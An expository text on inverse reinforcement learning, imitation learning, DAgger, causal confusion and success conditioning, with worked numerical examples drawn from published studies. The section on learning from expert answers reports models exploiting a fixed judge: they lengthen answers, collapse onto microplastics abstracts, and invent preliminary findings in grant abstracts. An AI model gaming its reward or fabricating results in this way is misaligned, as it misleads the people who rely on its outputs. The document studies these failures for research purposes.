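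The observer might try to infer her planning habits and her goals together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't separate the two. The same cramming could come from a pupil who plans perfectly and likes to cram, one who hates cramming and always picks what she likes least, or one who has no goals and simply crams. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these absurd explanations are about as simple as any other.

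The reply is that observers have evidence besides behaviour. The pupil may say that she wishes she had started earlier, and most people know procrastination from their own lives. This is a good reply for familiar mistakes. It is less useful when the observer doesn't understand the expert's work, and that lack of understanding is often why the designer wanted to infer the reward.

Inferring the reward from behaviour also doesn't correct the selection bias from studying only winners. If most of the top firms in an industry gambled and got lucky, a method that treats them as experts will infer that taking risks was their goal.

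### Doing better than the expert

A learner that matches an expert's totals normally copies the expert's faults too. One way to outperform the expert is to show the learner several performances of different quality and say which are better. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Daniel Brown and colleagues trained a reward function to agree with such rankings, then trained a learner on it. In video games and simulated robot tasks, the learner often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

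Suppose three pupils practised for 20%, 40% and 60% of each evening and came third, second and first. A reward that rises with practice explains the ranking, but a learner trained on it may practise for longer than any of them. That again takes a trait beyond the range of the records, with all the risks that matching avoids. If the better pupils also played the violin more, we can't tell from the ranking which activity to credit.

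The other way is to use failures. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Kyriacos Shiarlis, João Messias and Shimon Whiteson (2016) trained a learner to match the feature totals of successful demonstrations while staying away from those of failed ones. If the failing pupils have totals of (2, 2) and the top pupil has (6, 2), only practice distinguishes them, so the violin gets no credit. Toothbrushing would get no credit for executives' success either, because unsuccessful people also brush their teeth. But comparing successes with failures doesn't remove confounders such as family income.

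### What do hockey players want?

Professional sport seems well suited to the method, because the players are experts and the leagues record nearly everything they do. Luo, Schulte and Poupart (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports*, wanted to measure the value of players whose work rarely leads directly to a goal. They applied maximum-entropy inference to 4.5 million events from 1,202 games in the National Hockey League's 2018–19 season. They inferred a reward for the home team by treating the away team's habits as part of the environment, then inferred one for the away team in the same way.

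The plain method failed to learn that goals matter. It matches how often players are in each situation, and goals are so rare in ice hockey that they hardly affect those frequencies. Luo and colleagues therefore added a term that pulled the inferred reward towards one that gives 1 for a goal and 0 for everything else. They had to supply the true objective by hand and used the inference to estimate the value of the other situations.

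Defencemen made up 32 of the top 50 players in the resulting ranking. Of two earlier rankings based only on goals, one had a single defensive player in its top 50 and the other had none. The new scores also correlated more closely with most of the league's standard statistics, such as assists and shots. But a player's score is the sum of the values of all his actions, so it also rises with playing time. Among defensive players, its correlation with games played was 0.96. A large part of the ranking may therefore reflect how often coaches picked each player. Nobody tested whether a team that pursued the inferred reward would win more.

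### Learning from expert answers

Since 2025, researchers have used the same idea to train language models on tasks where good answers are easy to collect but hard to score. Usually, a judge model learns to tell expert answers from those of the model being trained, and that model gets a higher reward when the judge classifies its answer as an expert's.

This resembles matching totals. If the experts' answers are longer than the learner's, the judge will score long answers higher. Once the learner's answers become longer than the experts', the judge can tell them apart by length and starts to score them lower. An ordinary reward model stays fixed during training, so the learner can keep getting reward for length.

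*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one model as both learner and judge. The judge is given an expert answer and a learner's answer to the same question, and either decides which is the expert's or declares a tie. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge, which is given one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the expert set. The table compares these inferred rewards with plain fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that trains the model to predict the expert's answer word by word. The last column shows models that received a reward for correct answers.

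| Task | Fine-tuning on expert answers | Inferred reward | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers (Bou) | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Number puzzles solved in code (Bou) | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Chemical formulas (Bou) | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |
| Number puzzles with a target of 24 (Cai) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, largest model (Cai) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
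| Poems preferred to the expert's, largest model (Cai) | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The expert answers for multiplication contained only the final number, which may explain why the result looks so extreme. Fine-tuning taught the model to write that number down directly. With the inferred reward, the model could work as it liked before answering, and the judge saw only the answer. Fine-tuning did better on chemical formulas, perhaps because working things out first matters less there. In general mathematics, fine-tuning left the model slightly below the 44.2% it scored before training.

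Bou and colleagues trained longer with the inferred reward than with the reward for correct answers, so in the first three rows the last two columns aren't an even comparison. Their best results also needed large judges. With a much smaller judge, accuracy on the puzzles in code fell from 87.8% to 71.8%.

The judge has to keep learning. In one experiment, Bou and colleagues asked a model to write research paper abstracts, using only biomedical examples but not telling the model the subject. They first used a fixed judge and gave it the subject, along with a real abstract to compare with each generated one. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the judge trained alongside the model, the abstracts stayed varied and nearly all were biomedical.

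Even then, a learner can return to old tricks that the judge no longer catches. Cai and colleagues found that their model cycled through a fixed set of tricks, so they drew half of the judge's training cases from a store of past answers. Without this store, their smallest model's score in general mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning. They also found it hard to extract a stable list of the traits the judge rewarded, because these could change greatly during training. The method would therefore give a designer a better model without explaining what makes an answer good.

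A judge may also learn to recognise the experts' style instead of the quality of their reasoning. To prevent this, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried counting the learner's own reasoning as a good example if it reached the expert's answer, and adding expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples. Their method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine model-task combinations, though only when they picked the best of three versions of the reward for each one. On one set of school mathematics problems, a model scored 85.8% with the best version, 70.1% with fine-tuning and 38.4% with the version that scored every token. Comparing a final answer with the expert's is also close to checking whether it is correct, which isn't possible for a poem.

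Bou and colleagues' most ambitious test was writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone. Evaluators with biomedical training saw a real abstract beside a generated one and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, which is close to chance. For the best of three leading commercial models, the rate was 37%. As training went on, the model increasingly justified its hypotheses with preliminary findings, as successful proposals often do, but it had no real findings to report and made them up.

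The judge couldn't penalise this because it received only titles and abstracts, which didn't show whether the research had happened, just as the record of practice time didn't show difficulty. All the examples also came from funded proposals, so the judge couldn't learn what separates them from rejected ones. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge, which would at least allow the judge to detect invented ones.

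Inferring a goal and copying behaviour may be less distinct than these comparisons suggest. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that plain fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward for each token. A developer can recover these rewards by comparing the finished model's probability for each token with the probability from an earlier stage of the same training, and then use them for reinforcement learning.

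## Can a learner simply copy experts, or its own past successes?

Copying an expert works well if the learner can see what the expert was reacting to and stays in situations like those the expert faced. A learner can also copy its own best attempts. This is safe if "success" means what the designer wants, but progress can be very slow.

The direct way to copy experts is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation. This method doesn't use a reward function, so the policy has no reward to hack.

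### Small errors that grow

A learner that copies an expert can still fail, because its own actions determine which situations it faces next. Suppose the boy copies the study habits of a pupil who has never missed a homework deadline, and one evening he misses one. Her records include no evening when she was behind, so he has to guess what to do, and a bad guess leaves him further behind.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. If the copy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and each step of the task costs at most 1, then over T steps

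extra cost ≤ T²ε

If a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erring at each step and never recovers from a mistake, it spends an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task. The average would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step. The bound is 10 steps.

Their remedy is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the expert's advice on the learner's own situations:

1. Train a policy on the expert's records.
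2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the records, train again on everything, and repeat.

After enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover in a step or two, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert who stays available, and a human driver can't safely demonstrate what to do just before a crash.

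Later theory suggests that the T² is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copies trained, as is common, to give the expert's actions a high probability rather than to minimise the number of wrong predictions. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, this training limits the chance that the copy departs from the expert at any point in a run. If that chance is 0.001, the expected loss over 100 steps is at most 0.1, however badly things go after a mistake. The number of demonstrations needed then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Without further assumptions, no method that can ask the expert questions improves on this.

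In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the copy and the expert, as a share of the total reward, didn't widen as the task got longer. But the theory assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Foster and colleagues accept that copies are probably unstable in practice and that questioning the expert probably helps.

### More information, worse driving

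A learner that copies an expert can perform worse when it has more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why with an example in which two networks learn to drive by copying a person. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

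This bad rule can look very accurate. Suppose the driver brakes ten times in an hour, for five seconds each time. A policy that brakes whenever the light was on a second ago is wrong only in the first second of each braking and the first second after it. That makes 20 errors in 3,600 seconds, so it predicts her braking correctly 99.4% of the time. But when the policy drives, nobody else presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

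This is success producing the trait in another form, since braking causes the light. Testing the copy on more of the expert's driving won't expose the error, because the light goes with braking there too. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which one network also saw the car's recent path:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
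| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot, but the other measures point the same way. The network that predicted the expert better drove worse.

To study the effect in a controlled setting, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what the learner saw in five standard tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. In the video games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Learners that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well as learners that didn't, or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

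To fix this, they first train one network while hiding a random subset of the features at each step, so that it learns a policy for every subset. Then they look for the subset that works. They can run the network with various subsets and use the total reward of each run to estimate how much each feature helps or harms, or they can ask the expert about situations in which the policies' actions differ most. On the hopping robot and a simple driving task, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of runs. DAgger can also correct the confusion, because the expert will say "brake" while the light is off, but it needed hundreds of questions on the driving task and tens of thousands on the robot.

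Asking the expert didn't work in the video games, so the fix there depended on measuring rewards. That doesn't help a designer who turned to copying because she couldn't measure success. The method also did worse when each feature mixed relevant and irrelevant information, as raw pixels do.

### Repairs on robots

More recent work has tried the idea on harder tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other. During training, six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places. With ordinary imitation, the robot succeeded 89% of the time when these cubes were present and 23% without them. With de Haan's method of searching over subsets, it succeeded 96% and 82% of the time. The researchers also argue that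 the features don't have to be separated first, which makes the method easier to use with camera images.

Varying the demonstrations is a simpler remedy, and one version of it did even better. When the demonstrations included one to six irrelevant cubes in varying colours and positions, a learner that simply copied them succeeded 91% of the time on the empty table. When every demonstration had six cubes, varying only their colours and positions raised success to just 34%. So this remedy works well if the designer can guess what will change.

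Experts can also say what matters. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people taught a real robot arm by guiding it with a joystick. They also stuck markers on the important objects and described aloud what they were doing. The training program used the markers and descriptions to hide the rest of the scene, then taught the robot to pick out the same things without help.

Ten students each had five minutes per method to teach the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. They managed about nine demonstrations with explanations or eleven without. The robot that learned from explained demonstrations brought the cup to the machine in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain copying. The study was small, and eight of the students had worked with robots before, but the result is consistent with the finding that reasons helped reward models distinguish a large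 cube from a red one. The method still fails if the teacher forgets to mention something important.

### Better at predicting, worse at playing

Even a copy with none of these faults has no way to prefer a better move over the expert's. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) compares two networks of the same design. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, while the second network was trained to predict moves from human games. The second network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

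A designer who chose between the two networks by their agreement with experts would have picked the weaker player. The developers of Deep Thought had found the same thing in chess when they adjusted its weights to agree with grandmasters. AlphaGo Zero could do better than its human predecessors because it learned from who won, information that copying doesn't use.

### Copying what worked

*Success conditioning* uses the results of attempts to guide imitation, without full reinforcement learning. The learner makes many attempts, the designer discards the failures, and the learner trains to imitate the rest. Developers of language models routinely sample many answers to a problem, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them. A related method trains one policy on all the attempts, each labelled with its result, and then gives the policy the label for a good result as input.

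Both versions keep luck along with skill. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a gambling example. A safe action always pays 1. A gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, so it averages −2.5. If past attempts used the two equally often, then among the attempts that returned 1, two-thirds were safe and one-third were lucky gambles. A policy that imitates them will gamble a third of the time and earn

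⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

although it asked for 1 and could have had it every time. More data won't change this, because the lost gambles are missing however many attempts the designer collects. It is survivorship bias again, now inside a training method.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way reliably achieves its target result only if that result gives no information about how chance events turned out. The safe action meets this condition, but a return of 1 doesn't, because it implies that any gamble won. Their fix, ESPER, groups attempts by what the learner did and adjusts the groups until they no longer help a second network predict chance events. The learner then trains on each group's average return, which includes the group's failures. The table gives average scores, where 1 is the best possible.

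| Task | Asking for a high return | Estimating the value of each action | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Researchers had mostly tested the older methods on tasks where the same actions always lead to the same result, so luck had rarely been a factor.

### Calling a miss a hit

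Designers sometimes relabel failures to avoid wasting them. If a robot aims a ball at the left bin and it lands in the right one, they label the attempt a success at reaching the right bin. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that imitating these relabeled attempts can make a policy worse.

Suppose a throw to the left lands in the left bin 60% of the time and in the right bin 40% of the time, and the reverse is true of throws to the right. The robot already does the best it can. Told to hit a bin, it always throws that way and succeeds 60% of the time. The designer now asks for each bin equally often, relabels every throw by where it landed, and trains the robot on the results. Of the balls in the left bin, 60% came from throws to the left and 40% from throws to the right. The robot copies these proportions, so its success rate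 falls to

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

This is a drop of 13%, by coincidence the same as in Eysenbach and colleagues' own example.

They explain the loss by splitting the method into two steps. Relabelling first averages the robot's behaviour over all its tasks, which mixes throws meant for the right bin into the examples for the left. Imitating the successes then gives more weight to the actions that worked. The second step always improves the policy, but the first can worsen it by more. In some tasks, each further round makes the policy worse, even with larger networks or more data. If the robot kept only the throws that were aimed at the left bin and landed there, it would go on throwing left every time.

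### Why imitating real successes cannot do harm

These results seem to condemn a method that many developers use successfully. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, resolves much of the conflict by working out what the plain version does. It has one task, and each attempt either succeeds or fails at the true objective. Let π₀ be the reference policy, which made the attempts. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of success after taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as before, and let V(s) be the average chance of success from s. The new policy takes each action as often as successful attempts did:

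π₊(a | s) = P(a | s, success) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

When a learner copies its own past successes, Bayes' rule implies that actions that succeed more often than average become more common, those that succeed less often become rarer, and those that make no difference stay as common as before. For example, if brushing its teeth has no effect on success and the learner did it in half of its attempts, it would keep doing it half the time, whereas a learner rewarded for brushing would learn to do it as often as it could.

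If the learner uses the new policy for one choice and then carries on as before, its chance of success is the average of Q under the new shares:

Σ π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a)² / V(s) = V(s) + (variance of Q) / V(s)

A variance is never negative, so the new choice is at least as good as the old one in every situation. Replacing the choices one step at a time therefore produces a complete new policy that is at least as likely to succeed as the old one.

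Dividing the gain by V(s) gives the variance of Q divided by V(s)², which Russo calls the *action-influence*. It measures how much the learner's own random choices affect its success. He proves that three quantities are exactly equal in every situation:

relative improvement = χ²(π₊, π₀) = action-influence

Improvement here means the gain from changing one choice. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the new and old choices, the same measure that Laidlaw and colleagues used to keep a learner near its reference policy.

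Russo's smallest example has two actions, which succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. The reference policy takes each half the time and succeeds with probability 0.5. Among its successes, the two actions have shares of 0.495 and 0.505, so the new policy succeeds with probability

0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

The improvement is 0.00005, or 0.0001 as a fraction of 0.5. The action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)² = 0.0001. Each action's share changed by 1% of its old value, so χ² is 0.01² = 0.0001. Always taking the better action would succeed with probability 0.505, so one round closes only 1% of the gap between 0.5 and 0.505.

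More generally, success conditioning gives the exact solution to a *trust-region* problem, in which a learner looks for the largest improvement it can make without moving too far from its current policy. Improvement means the gain estimated in the situations the old policy visits. The limit on movement is

Σ d₊(s) χ²(π, π₀) ≤ Σ d₊(s) × action-influence(s)

where d₊(s) is how often successful attempts pass through situation s. Other trust-region methods need a designer to choose the limit, and most of them measure movement with the KL divergence. In success conditioning the data set the limit. It is also very strict about rare actions. If the learner succeeds half the time, one round can at most double an action's share, so an action it takes once in a million attempts rises to two in a million even if it always works.

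The designer can use this identity to check how much training on successes has improved the policy, because she can calculate χ² from the old and new policies without running either again. If the policy has barely changed, χ² is small and so is the improvement.

### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee also holds when some successes come from luck. In the gambling example, imitating successes gave an average of −0.17. Paster and colleagues compared the new policy with the result it was told to achieve, 1, and it fell well short. Russo compares a new policy with the one it started from. In this example, that reference policy gambled half the time and averaged −0.75, so imitation improved on it. Lucky gambles slow the learner down but can't make it worse, because gambles still succeed less often than safe actions.

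Luck causes another problem when the copy is imperfect. Successful attempts pass through lucky situations more often than the learner will, so it may have practised most for situations it rarely meets. Russo bounds the resulting change in the chance of success by

√(MΔ / 2)

where Δ is the copy's prediction error beyond that of a perfect copy, and M is the largest factor by which successful attempts over-represent any situation. When a language model writes a word, the word simply joins the text, with no chance involved, so M is 1. If Δ is 0.02, the loss is at most 10 percentage points.

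The learner also needs data on everything that influenced the choices it copies. Its own attempts normally meet this condition, because it based its choices only on the data it had, but other people's attempts may not. In the school example, 78 of the 137 pupils who passed had skipped the easy exercises. A learner that imitated all 137 without data on each pupil's strength would recommend skipping 57% of the time. Pupils who followed its recommendations would pass about 65% of the time, compared with 68.5% before, because strong pupils had skipped more often and passed anyway, and the learner would recommend skipping to weak pupils too.

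### When a high score replaces success

Many tasks produce a score instead of a success or a failure, and designers often keep only the attempts above some threshold. Suppose the earlier example had a second gamble, which pays 5 half the time and loses 15 the other half. A reference policy that uses all three actions equally averages −2.2. If the designer keeps only returns above 1, the only attempts left are wins from the second gamble. The learner will then take that gamble every time and average −5.

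Nothing has gone wrong with the guarantee, which now applies to the chance of scoring above 1. That chance has risen from 17% to 50%. But it is a proxy for the average return, and Russo gives a formula for how well any such proxy works in a given situation:

gain using the proxy / gain using true success = √(proxy's action-influence / true action-influence) × correlation

In the gambling example, the correlation between each action's effect on the proxy and its effect on the true objective is −0.81, so the policy gets worse.

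A moderate threshold can help because it may separate good actions from bad ones more sharply. Russo imagines 100 actions with scores from 0 to 1. One reliably scores around 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1. Suppose the 99 each follow a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5, and the learner starts by choosing at random, so it picks the good action 1% of the time. Keeping only attempts that score above 0.8 raises this to 3.0% in one round. Keeping only those above 0.99 lowers it to 0.2%, because the erratic actions reach such scores more often. Studying only the very top performers favours risk-takers for the same reason.

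The safe alternative is to keep each attempt with a probability equal to its score on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall chance of keeping an attempt then equals the average score, so the guarantee applies to the true objective. In this example the good action's share rises to 1.8%, less than with the moderate threshold. In the gambling example, with returns rescaled so that −15 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, the average return improves from −2.2 to −1.7.

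### Many rounds

Because one round does so little, a designer will want to repeat it. Russo left open where repetition leads. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) show that, for a broad class of tasks, repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes took. A closely related earlier result, for a method called reward-weighted regression, required the starting policy to take every action.

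In the first gambling example, each round halves the gamble's share relative to the safe action's. The average return after k rounds is

1 − 3.5 / (1 + 2ᵏ)

which is −0.17 after one round, 0.89 after five and above 0.99 after ten. So the learner does eventually get the safe payment almost every time, provided that it makes fresh attempts in each round. Paster and colleagues' learner had only a fixed set of old attempts.

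Russo's two actions are so similar that the learner needs 148 rounds to close 90% of the gap. Brun and Sun show that in tasks with a single choice, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best policy grows at most like log(1/ε). In Russo's example, that means about 115 more rounds for each tenfold reduction in the remaining gap. For longer tasks in which later rewards count for less, their limit is 1/εᵖ, where p depends on the task and can be very large. These are worst-case limits, so ordinary tasks may need fewer rounds.

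All these results assume that the learner copies the exact proportions of actions among its successes. With a limited number of attempts, a good but rare action may not succeed in one round. Its share can then fall to zero, and further rounds will not bring it back. They also will not introduce an action the learner never tried, so a program that copied only its own successes would need a starting policy that at least occasionally does whatever the best performers do.
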